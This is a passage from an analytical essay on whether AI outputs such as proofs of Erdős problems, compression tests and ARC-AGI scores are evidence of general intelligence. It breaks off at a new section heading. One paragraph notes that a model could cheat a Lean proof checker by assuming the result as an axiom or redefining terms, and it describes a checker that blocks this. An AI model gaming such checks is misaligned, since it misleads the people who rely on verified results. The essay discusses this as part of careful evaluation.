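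The researchers tested understanding in two ways. One was a selective test, which compared how well a model chose the right answer from several candidates with how well it produced its own. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing them. Both models did so on seven of the datasets. The models fell further behind people at choosing when the wrong answers were harder to tell from the right one. When choosing summaries of news articles, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time if the alternatives were obviously wrong but 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high.

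In the interrogative test, a model answered questions about something it had just produced. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then said, when asked, that they had sketched only one. People who read the models' texts answered such questions more accurately than the models did.

The evidence is weaker in places than the headline result suggests. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. For pictures, Midjourney did the drawing and other systems answered the questions, so the gap was between different programs. The systems that chose between pictures were also right more often than the generator was, so the claim that pictures show the paradox depends on the reasonable but untested assumption that average people would draw worse than Midjourney. Some earlier research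 that the paper cites also found that models could identify and correct mistakes in their own text.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and it remains unclear whether the gap persists in current ones. GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of reasoning, but the paradox is about the difference between two abilities. To measure that difference, researchers would have to give current models and people the same paired tests. In 2026, Singh and colleagues tested a Granite model that used rare words fluently after losing the ability to define them. This shows that a model can still lose one ability and keep the other, although the researchers had deliberately compressed this one.

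A good essay by a person is evidence of many other abilities that usually accompany essay writing. The 2023 results undermine the common shortcut of inferring those abilities from a model's essay, so anyone who credits a model with them has to test them separately.

### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known argument that fluent text shows no understanding. "Stochastic" means governed by probabilities. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". On their account, the text seems coherent because readers look for meaning in it, as they would in something a person wrote.

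Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, returned to the argument in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026). She writes that people associate fluent language with intelligence, but that it is a mistake to infer that a fluent model is intelligent. She is right, but this leaves open what to conclude from other things a model does, such as finding an error in a program.

The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the term "stochastic parrot" described models that only predicted text, before developers had worked out how to post-train them well, and that today's models are very different. Mitchell seems to partly agree. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical essay on the debate, she now says that "AI systems" built around language models don't count as stochastic parrots. But post-training doesn't obviously answer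 the original argument, because a model could learn which sentences people reward without connecting any of them to the world.

A stronger reply is that training a system to predict text alone can reward it for keeping an internal record of something the text describes. For example, it may be easier to predict a program's output by tracking the values of its variables than by remembering which symbols usually follow one another. Knowing a model's training goal isn't enough to tell whether it has such a record, so the model itself has to be examined.

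Skill-Mix tests a narrower version of the claim. Yu and colleagues counted a model as going beyond a stochastic parrot if it could correctly use combinations of skills and topics absent from its training data. GPT-4 probably met that standard in 2023. Bender and colleagues could accept this result, because a system can combine familiar pieces in new ways without understanding them.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates several claims that people make under the same name. One is that models match patterns in a brittle way, which researchers can test by changing the problems. Others are that models reason by the wrong kind of internal process, have no real goals, or lack an ingredient that no computation could provide. The essay calls the last claim "unkillable". If no possible output would count against a claim, outputs can't support it either, and the disagreement is about what "understanding"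 and "intelligence" mean.

### Judging the product or the process

Researchers disagree in a similar way about creativity. Some judge it by its products, so a new and valuable poem is creative whoever or whatever made it. Others judge it by the process, asking whether the maker had a goal, recognised good ideas and rejected bad ones.

Someone who looks only at the products might give Kamb and Ganguli's networks some credit for making pictures that nobody has seen before. Someone who looks at the process would point out that each pixel follows its nearest match, and that no part of the network evaluates the whole picture. The two could also disagree about people. If two comedians tell the same excellent joke, and one of them heard it the night before, only the process distinguishes them.

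Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from behaviour, so they judge a system by what it produces. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces their argument to functionalism, a theory of mind that focuses on what a system does.

The process matters for general intelligence largely because it affects what the system can do next. A table of sums and a program that adds give the same answers until a question falls outside the table, so a tester can tell them apart by asking such a question, even without looking inside them. Bubeck and colleagues did something similar when they altered the unicorn's code before asking for the horn. The comedian who invented the joke is also more likely to produce another.

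Someone who cares about process can learn a good deal from outputs if the tests vary enough. That won't satisfy someone who thinks creativity requires intention or experience, because no set of outputs directly reveals those. But most definitions of general intelligence in this debate concern abilities and don't require a system to experience anything.

### Which outputs are hardest to explain narrowly?

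Four features make it less likely that a system without general intelligence produced an output, but each can mislead when it appears alone.

| Feature | Explanation it counts against | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The system specialises in one kind of task | The training data may cover all the tasks |
| Difficulty | Common patterns are enough | Some things that are hard for people, such as long multiplication, are easy for simple programs |
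| Correctness | The system assembles plausible fragments | It may have made many attempts and kept the one that worked |
| Distance from training data | The system recalls or lightly edits existing work | Nonsense is also far from the training data |

Correctness matters most when an answer has many steps that depend on one another. Suppose a system can recognise ten plausible next steps at each point in a 20-step proof, but has to guess which one is right. If only one works each time, it has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding the proof in a single attempt. By contrast, a wrong leg in a picture of trousers leaves the rest of the picture intact.

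Success across many subjects adds little evidence of general intelligence if the model could have recalled the answers in every subject from its training data. This is the main weakness in Chen and colleagues' argument, since outsiders can't search most leading models' training data to check. Success across subjects is much stronger evidence when the problems in each subject also have a structure the model hasn't seen, because recall then doesn't explain the results.

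The best evidence would therefore be correct answers to difficult problems in many fields, with new structures in each. But a developer who tries 1,000 tasks and publishes the 20 most impressive results can make a narrow system look broad. Developers can prevent this by drawing tasks at random, as Yu and colleagues did, and reporting failures along with successes.

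## What do mathematical and scientific discoveries by models add?

In 2026, language models began to solve mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. A solution to an open problem is stronger evidence of general intelligence than a plausible story, because a proof has to be correct, and a computer can often check it. If nobody had found the solution before, the model can't have copied it from its training data.

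Suppose an observer gives a model a 20% chance of having general intelligence. The observer thinks the model would solve a certain open problem with probability 0.2 if it had general intelligence and 0.01 if it didn't. A solution then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the observer's estimate from 20% to about 83%. A failure lowers it only to about 17%, because most generally intelligent people can't solve open problems either. The 0.01 is the most debatable figure, since a system might be extremely good at mathematics and at little else.

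Establishing that a problem was open also takes some care. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who lists Erdős's problems on a website, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed.

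### From scored programs to checked proofs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early system that used a language model to make mathematical discoveries. The model writes many short programs, another program runs and scores each one, and a search loop puts the best ones back into the model's prompt as examples to improve on. In one task, the programs had to build the largest possible set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three points in a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known set had 496. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a similar loop to improve longer programs.

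This method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so a program has no object to score. For these problems, researchers can use Lean, a programming language for proofs. The proof's author writes the theorem and every step in Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules.

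A model could cheat on a proof by assuming the result as an extra axiom, or by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker called Comparator that rejects both tricks. It accepts a proof only if the theorem and all its definitions match those in a trusted copy exactly.

Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the original proof was 18 pages long, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. A model that fails to produce a Lean proof may therefore still have found a correct argument.

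Lean also can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. Two of OpenAI's most famous claims had this problem.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

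In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind particle physics, "exists" in a rigorous sense, which is part of another prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that under the problem's official description, this weak kind of existence does not count unless the solver also proves certain further properties, which OpenAI had not done. If he is right, the Lean proof could be correct and still not solve the existence part of the problem.

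### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

The mathematician Terence Tao has objected that most evidence about AI in mathematics comes from uncontrolled demonstrations. Companies announce their successes but not their failures. They often don't disclose the number of attempts, the cost or the amount of human help, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. For instance, OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026. Its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, it didn't disclose how many.

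Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, responded with a fixed test. From the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult. Each had to be a problem whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model could try each problem only once, and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. The models had programming tools and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access or human guidance.

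OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a version from before its release, solved two of the 68. The other four models, which included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. (A graph here is a network of points joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops.)

| Problem | What Astra showed | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
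|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums can fit into a smaller range than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | If every finite part of a graph is close enough to two-colourable, three colours are enough for the whole graph | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from a set of n numbers have far more prime factors between them than log n | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
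| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every rational growth rate from 1 up to 2 occurs in a certain family of problems about graphs | 1 of 3 | $617 |

There were 172 attempts at the other 63 problems, between two and five for most problems, and all failed. The attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. Only the two solutions from the original test count towards Astra's score of 3%.

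A score of 3% is better than it sounds, because nobody had solved any of these problems before and most people with general intelligence would score zero. The score is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, counting solutions by anyone using any method. Many of these solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. None of the models Epoch had tested by then could have learned these solutions in training, because their training data ended in June or earlier.

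### Model, search or checker?

A checker that tests only complete proofs does little to help a mediocre model find a long proof by guessing, so the checker probably doesn't deserve most of the credit. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and a system must choose among ten plausible options at each one. With feedback after every step, it would need at most 200 guesses. If it learned only whether the whole proof worked, each complete guess would have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success, and a thousand guesses would raise this to at most 1 in 10¹⁷.

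Lean's help is somewhere between these two cases. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it leads towards the theorem, and a system can write valid steps forever without getting closer to a proof. A model therefore has to choose a promising direction itself, though Lean can prevent it from building on an invalid step.

Epoch's results also suggest that the model matters most. All five models had the same checker, tools and budget, but only Astra solved any problems. Its two-problem lead is less likely to be luck because it went on to solve problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts at them, always for less than $300. The other four models each tried both problems once and solved neither. In an earlier test on open conjectures about number sequences, Adamczewski found that neither a more elaborate agent nor the collection of papers improved accuracy over a basic setup.

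In FunSearch, the search loop accounts for more of the result. The model suggested a great many small variations, and the loop kept or discarded them based on their scores. A good result from such a system is weaker evidence of the model's ability, because a less capable model could have supplied some of the variations.

Mathematicians get credit for their theorems even though they also try many approaches, abandon the ones that fail and rely on referees to find their mistakes. One difference is that a good mathematician can usually tell a sound argument from a faulty one without a machine. OpenAI's large release in October gives some idea of how reliable a model's proofs are when nobody has checked them by computer.

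### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Their subjects ranged from number theory to statistical physics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

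About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs.

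Three out of 722 is a very low error rate, but it comes from the first day and counts only the errors that people found and OpenAI could not repair. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Independent checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean.

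Opinions of the collection vary widely. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who proved its result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would get "an instant Fields Medal". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

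Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems suggests a success rate of about 9%. This is only a rough estimate, because one family can contain several results, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it hasn't released the prompts or the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland regards that claim as unverified until other people can repeat the results.

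How much this selection matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. Thousands of failures would show that the model is unreliable, but a correct proof of a hard theorem would still be hard to find by luck. People don't usually discount a mathematician's best theorem because of the ideas the mathematician discarded. But anyone who wants to know how broad the model's abilities are needs to see the failures, because the successes could come from a few kinds of problem that happen to suit it.

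### How much was already in the literature?

The ten results that OpenAI announced in August also came from an early version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000. The model generated the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote the Lean proofs.

Experts soon found that two of the most exciting results relied on recent ideas without citing them properly. One was about how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Its central argument had appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising it. The other showed that some groups, which are algebraic structures, can't be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. Its main step combined ideas from papers published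 in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that OpenAI at first claimed there had been no progress on these problems for at least a decade, but later changed the wording. OpenAI responded that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

Hidden prior work makes a result less original, but the complete solution can still be new. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result about groups "creative and at the same time elementary". Scientific American's article credits the model's patience in assembling pieces of a puzzle, but patience alone isn't enough. The 476,000 papers in Epoch's collection make about 110 billion pairs, so a system that combines two papers has to be good at selecting ones that might fit together.

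People build on earlier work too. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent". Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solving even a famous problem may take only a small change to an existing method, and that experts can take a long time to tell whether an idea is new. A fair comparison would examine human papers as closely as model outputs, which the study of copied research ideas did not do.

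A model that was recalling one obscure solution to a problem would be more likely to give the same argument each time. Bloom's first impression is that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. Astra's two disproofs of problem 1, however, were essentially the same.

### Choosing problems, and fields without a checker

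Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems, but Epoch's test measures only the ability to answer questions. Litt writes that in his own research, finding the statement of an important intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. A model that proves a difficult theorem must find some intermediate statements itself, but a person still chose the theorem.

Doctoral students get credit for a discovery even if a supervisor suggested the problem, so human choice of problems is not a strong objection to calling a model's solution intelligent. It is a better objection to claims that models can do research on their own, but that may be changing. Several mathematicians suspect that the model behind the 722 manuscripts came up with some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's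 question about this.

A more serious objection is that the best results come from mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. Mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, and developers can automatically reward a model for correct proofs during training. A biologist may have to wait months for experimental results, and an economist may never find out whether a policy would have worked.

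The First Proof project tests models without a formal checker such as Lean. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had already solved but not published, and models answered in ordinary mathematical prose. In the first round, in February 2026, experts soon questioned several solutions that had looked credible. In the second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one, and judged them on correctness, originality and citations. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Models can therefore produce good proofs without a formal checker, but the referees still had a clear standard of correctness.

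Lean, a proof assistant, can check whether a theory is mathematically sound, but not whether it describes the world. The material behind OpenAI's Yang–Mills announcement included what the company called a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit replies that the proposed completion lacks the Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs, and so has nothing to do with the Standard Model.

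Great skill at mathematics alone would explain all 17 solved Erdős problems, so each further theorem adds less evidence of general intelligence than the one before. A discovery of similar difficulty in an unrelated field, such as biology or history, would add more.

### Proofs that explain

The physicist David Deutsch regards the ability to create new explanations as the essence of general intelligence. He says a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. A correct answer isn't enough for him. A proof with 1.2 million lines of code can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why.

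Some of Astra's proofs explain their results. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every tree with k points (Problem 548). For example, a graph with 10 points and 11 edges would have to contain every tree with 4 points. Bloom calls Astra's proof of the conjecture "surprisingly short and elegant".

The proof uses lists of the graph's n points in every possible order. Each list contributes the number of points that share an edge with its first point. If the graph has m edges, these numbers add up to exactly 2m(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the number of ways to arrange the other points. Astra also showed that if the graph doesn't contain the tree, the total can't be more than (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges must contain the tree.

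Other proofs needed a person to make sense of them. Astra used a sequence of matrices to disprove Erdős's conjecture in problem 1, and Bloom found it more natural to rewrite the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points. He considers the proof for problem 571 the most difficult of the five and expects understanding how it relates to earlier work to take time.

None of these discoveries amounts to a new theory on the scale of natural selection, which explained a vast range of seemingly unrelated facts. Hardly any people have produced such a theory either, so general intelligence can't require one. Deutsch can fairly answer that everybody creates smaller explanations, such as why a car won't start, but that makes famous theorems a poor test of his standard. A better test would be to have a model explain many unfamiliar events, including ordinary ones, and check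 whether its explanations correctly predict what happens when somebody changes the circumstances.

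## Can a better test be built from compression or novelty?

An explanation that predicts events correctly can also shorten their description. Newton's laws replaced long tables of planetary positions with a few equations, but Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit, so astronomers had to add corrections. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the orbit without them. In *SuperARC* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues use this example to argue that understanding something involves finding a short model of it. They built a test on this idea, and other researchers have tried related tests.

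### Finding a formula for a sequence

SuperARC's main test uses 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s. For each sequence, a language model has to produce a formula that reproduces it exactly. The table uses an invented sequence, 0101010101, to show how the researchers classify the answers.

| Kind of answer | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for the pattern | Repeat "01" five times | 1 |
| List of positions | Put a 1 in positions 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a 0 elsewhere | 1/10 |
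| Copy | Print "0101010101" | 1/100 |
| Wrong | Anything that gives a different sequence | 0 |

The overall score is:

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of a model's answers that are formulas, lists and copies, and each δ measures how well answers of that kind compress the sequences. To calculate δ for an answer, the researchers divide the estimated complexity of the sequence by that of the formula, both adjusted for length. They then apply the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps δ below 1. A formula as complex as its sequence gets a δ of 0.76, one twice as complex gets 0.46, and one a third as complex gets 0.995.

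The researchers give their own method a score of 1. Among the 28 language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored highest, at 0.042. It reproduced all 100 sequences, but only by listing positions. Its δ for these lists was 0.419, so they were typically more than twice as complex as the sequences. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 0.033, finding a real formula for six sequences and listing positions for 14. Fifteen models got every sequence wrong and scored zero, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, all from late 2025. The published results don't cover any models from 2026.

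Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at finding underlying rules while improving on tests designed around human abilities. But the scores of zero are suspicious, because a model that simply copied every sequence would have scored about 0.008, as GPT-4o mini did, and it is hard to believe that GPT-5.2 can't copy a short string of digits. It may have attempted real formulas and made small mistakes, or given answers in a form that didn't reproduce the sequence when evaluated. The researchers used only the simplest possible prompt, to avoid giving the models extra help. They showed that the scores hardly depend on which of the 100 sequences they include, but not whether a different prompt would change them.

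### A standard that favours its own method

For very short strings, the researchers' method runs an enormous number of tiny programs and records what each one prints. A string that many of them print counts as simple. For a longer string, the method cuts it into blocks, looks up each block's complexity, and adds up the results. If a block occurs m times, the method adds its complexity only once, plus log₂ m bits. For example, a block with a complexity of 10 bits that occurs eight times adds 13 bits to the total instead of 80.

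The top-scoring method also estimates the complexities used to calculate every score, so its own score is not an independent result. That score also seems to be a theoretical maximum, because Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues list the method in the same row as AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can run. They openly write that their method excels "by design".

A more basic problem is that the method relies on a precomputed table of tiny programs. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that combining blocks makes it more than a lookup table, but nobody would expect it to write a story or plan a journey. If the method deserves a perfect score, then such a score doesn't show general intelligence. The researchers accept that a system could excel at SuperARC while lacking common sense and social intelligence, and say the test covers only abstraction and prediction.

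Short binary strings are also awkward test material because the fixed number of bits that a programming language adds to any description matters a great deal when the string is short. In Python, the expression "10"\*6 produces a 12-bit string, but the expression's six characters take 48 bits to store. Adjusting for length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Most strings also have no short description. No method can shorten more than one string in 1,024 by ten bits or more. A copy is about the best answer for a random string, yet it earns less than a hundredth of a point. A better scoring rule would compare each answer with the best one available for that sequence.

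The models did considerably better when Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues added 90 sequences of ordinary whole numbers. The researchers think the models recognised familiar sequences and recalled their formulas, so they left these results out of the main ranking. That is a reasonable suspicion, but removing the material on which models do best also makes the ranking less representative of what they can do. Testing models on sequences generated by newly invented rules would help show whether they had recalled a formula or worked it out.

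Hector Zenil, who led the research, says in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that language models can do some very basic abstract reasoning, and that learning patterns from more data has taken them further than he expected. He attributes recent mathematical discoveries partly to symbolic tools that developers have connected to the models. That distinction is fair, but we can infer little about what these combined systems can do from a score of zero for the language models.

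### Writing programs that reproduce data

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use longer sequences and more varied material. They ask a model to write the shortest program that outputs a given sequence of bytes. The program's length is an upper limit on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. One of their examples has 74 bytes, or 592 bits, and includes runs such as 110, 113, 116, up to 173. A language model's probabilities can compress the sequence to 416 bits, while a program that describes the runs takes 320 bits in a small language they designed.

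Software runs each program, so a model gets no credit for a plausible but wrong answer. The supply of sequences is practically unlimited, and a model is unlikely to have seen many of them paired with a short program. The researchers used pieces of up to 128 bytes from speech recordings, human DNA and Wikipedia, and made artificial sequences by combining simple operations at random. The table shows the percentage of sequences that each model reproduced correctly. Yoran and colleagues trained SeqCoder-8B on a million of the artificial sequences and their programs.

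| Data | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Size of GPT-4o's correct programs compared with gzip | SeqCoder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 35.6 | 69.5 | 1.34 times | 0.0 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 15.0 | 36.4 | 1.43 times | 0.1 |
| Speech, main features only | 29.6 | 83.8 | 1.33 times | 0.1 |
| DNA | 24.8 | 50.3 | 1.73 times | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia text | 6.5 | 54.2 | 1.94 times | 0.0 |
| Artificial sequences | 33.3 | 44.7 | 1.65 times | 92.5 |

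GPT-4o's results on real data look better than they are. Yoran and colleagues examined samples of correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama and found that more than 95% of those for real data just repeated the input in some way, compared with only 20% of those for artificial sequences. Many of the wrong programs contained counting mistakes, such as repeating a number too many times.

SeqCoder's results show a problem with using this as a test of general intelligence. It was by far the best at artificial sequences, and its correct programs were 44% smaller than gzip's versions, but it almost never reproduced real data. A developer can therefore get an excellent score on one kind of sequence by training a narrow system for it, much as they can build a chess program. A high score would mean more if the same model achieved it on several kinds of data without special training for any of them.

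The tests on real data have a different weakness. Nobody knows the shortest program for 128 bytes of speech. Much of the recording may be noise that any program would have to copy, so a poor score could mean that the model missed a pattern or that there was hardly any pattern to find. Longer sequences contain more patterns, and gzip compressed 8-bit speech to 62% of its size in 128-byte pieces but to 40% in a million bytes. Yoran and colleagues could not test the models of 2024 on longer sequences because the models made too many mistakes. Newer models are much better at programming.

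### Solving puzzles by compressing them

In SuperARC and the KoLMogorov Test, compression is the task. CompressARC uses compression as a method for solving a different task, the grid puzzles in Chollet's ARC, whose first version researchers now call ARC-AGI-1. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, explain how it works:

1. For each puzzle, the software starts with a new, untrained neural network and some random noise.
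2. The network turns the noise into a probability for each colour in every cell of every grid, including the missing one.
3. Training reduces the sum of two costs. One is the number of bits needed to specify the noise, and the other is the number needed to correct the network's predictions for the known grids.
4. After 2,000 training steps, which take about 20 minutes, the software reads off the network's prediction for the missing grid.

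The training loss doesn't include the missing grid, so training never directly rewards a right answer. But the same parameters have to produce all the grids. If capturing the puzzle's rule gives the lowest loss on the known grids, the network will often apply that rule to the missing grid as well.

CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve and has no information about language or the world. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, while a standard image network that also trained only on the target puzzle solved 0.75%. Some of these puzzles can therefore be solved without general knowledge, so solving the easier ones is weak evidence that a system has any.

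This doesn't show that compression produced these abilities from nothing, because Liao and Gu designed the network by hand to treat colours as interchangeable and to handle rotated or reflected grids in the same way. They also built in operations such as moving a pattern by one cell. Chollet would count all this as built-in knowledge. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to improve the design, which may help explain why CompressARC solved 34.75% of those puzzles.

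CompressARC doesn't literally find a short program either. The loss it minimises treats the length of the network's 76,000 parameters as fixed. At 16 bits each, they would take up about 1.2 million bits, while even a puzzle with four pairs of the largest grids takes up only about 24,000. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that favouring simple descriptions within a well-designed network can be enough to work out an unfamiliar rule.

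Other narrow methods do better. Liao and Gu cite a brute-force search through possible rules that solved 40% of a separate, private set of puzzles. A score of 20% or even 40% on ARC-AGI-1 is thus quite likely even without general intelligence, so only a much higher score could be strong evidence of it.

### New tasks instead of new outputs

People who argue from novelty usually start with an output and ask whether anything like it existed before. In ARC, the novelty is in the task. The correct answer to a puzzle may be an ordinary grid, such as a red square on a black background, but the test-taker has to work out a rule it hasn't met. Because the designers can keep the puzzles secret and software can check the answers, nobody has to search the training data for a matching idea or judge whether the output is valuable.

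This works only while the tasks remain unfamiliar, and developers have built systems that do well on one version after another. ARC Prize has verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle. The Decoder reported that a company called Poetiq claimed to have surpassed average human performance on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Poetiq used existing models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, in a loop that generated answers and improved them using feedback. As in FunSearch, the loop contributed to the performance.

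A developer can also raise a score by paying for more computation, for example by having a model produce many answers and choose among them. ARC Prize therefore wants developers to report cost along with accuracy. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency, so cost is relevant, but it reflects how much computation a system uses and doesn't show how much experience the system needs.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grids with hundreds of small turn-based games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to work out how to win by trying things, then use what they have learned on harder levels. People can solve all of the games. At release, the best score among leading models was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports September scores of 62.7% with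 ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It tells the model what happens in the game, carries out the model's moves and determines how much earlier play the model can still see. The standard harness works the same way for all companies' models, while the other used features OpenAI designed for managing a long history. ARC Prize regards 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores.

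OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, while ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sceptics have focused on the harness, as in The Next Web's article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, also disputes that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

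The title overstates the objection, because even with the standard harness, the model solved much more than any earlier one had. The difference between the two scores suggests that many of Astra's remaining failures came from losing track of a long game, not from being unable to work out its rules. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that developers can hide a lack of long-term memory by using software to manage the text a model sees. A test of a complete system should include that software, but software that helps with one kind of game may not help a system remember what it learned at work a month earlier.

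Models may have improved so quickly because they became better at exploring unfamiliar situations in general, because developers trained them on similar games, or both. Training on similar games would make ARC-AGI-3 less unfamiliar even if the games in the test stayed secret. The score at release is less affected by such training, because developers had had little chance to prepare for that kind of game. Leading models could then solve most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but almost none of the games, so success at one kind of new task had not carried over to another.

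A stronger test would change its format each time, without notice, and focus on models' first scores. If models again scored near zero at first on the next unfamiliar format, that would suggest that they had learned one type of task. High scores from the start, across several formats, would be much better evidence of general intelligence than a score of 99.9% on one format after six months.

### Measuring how fast a model learns

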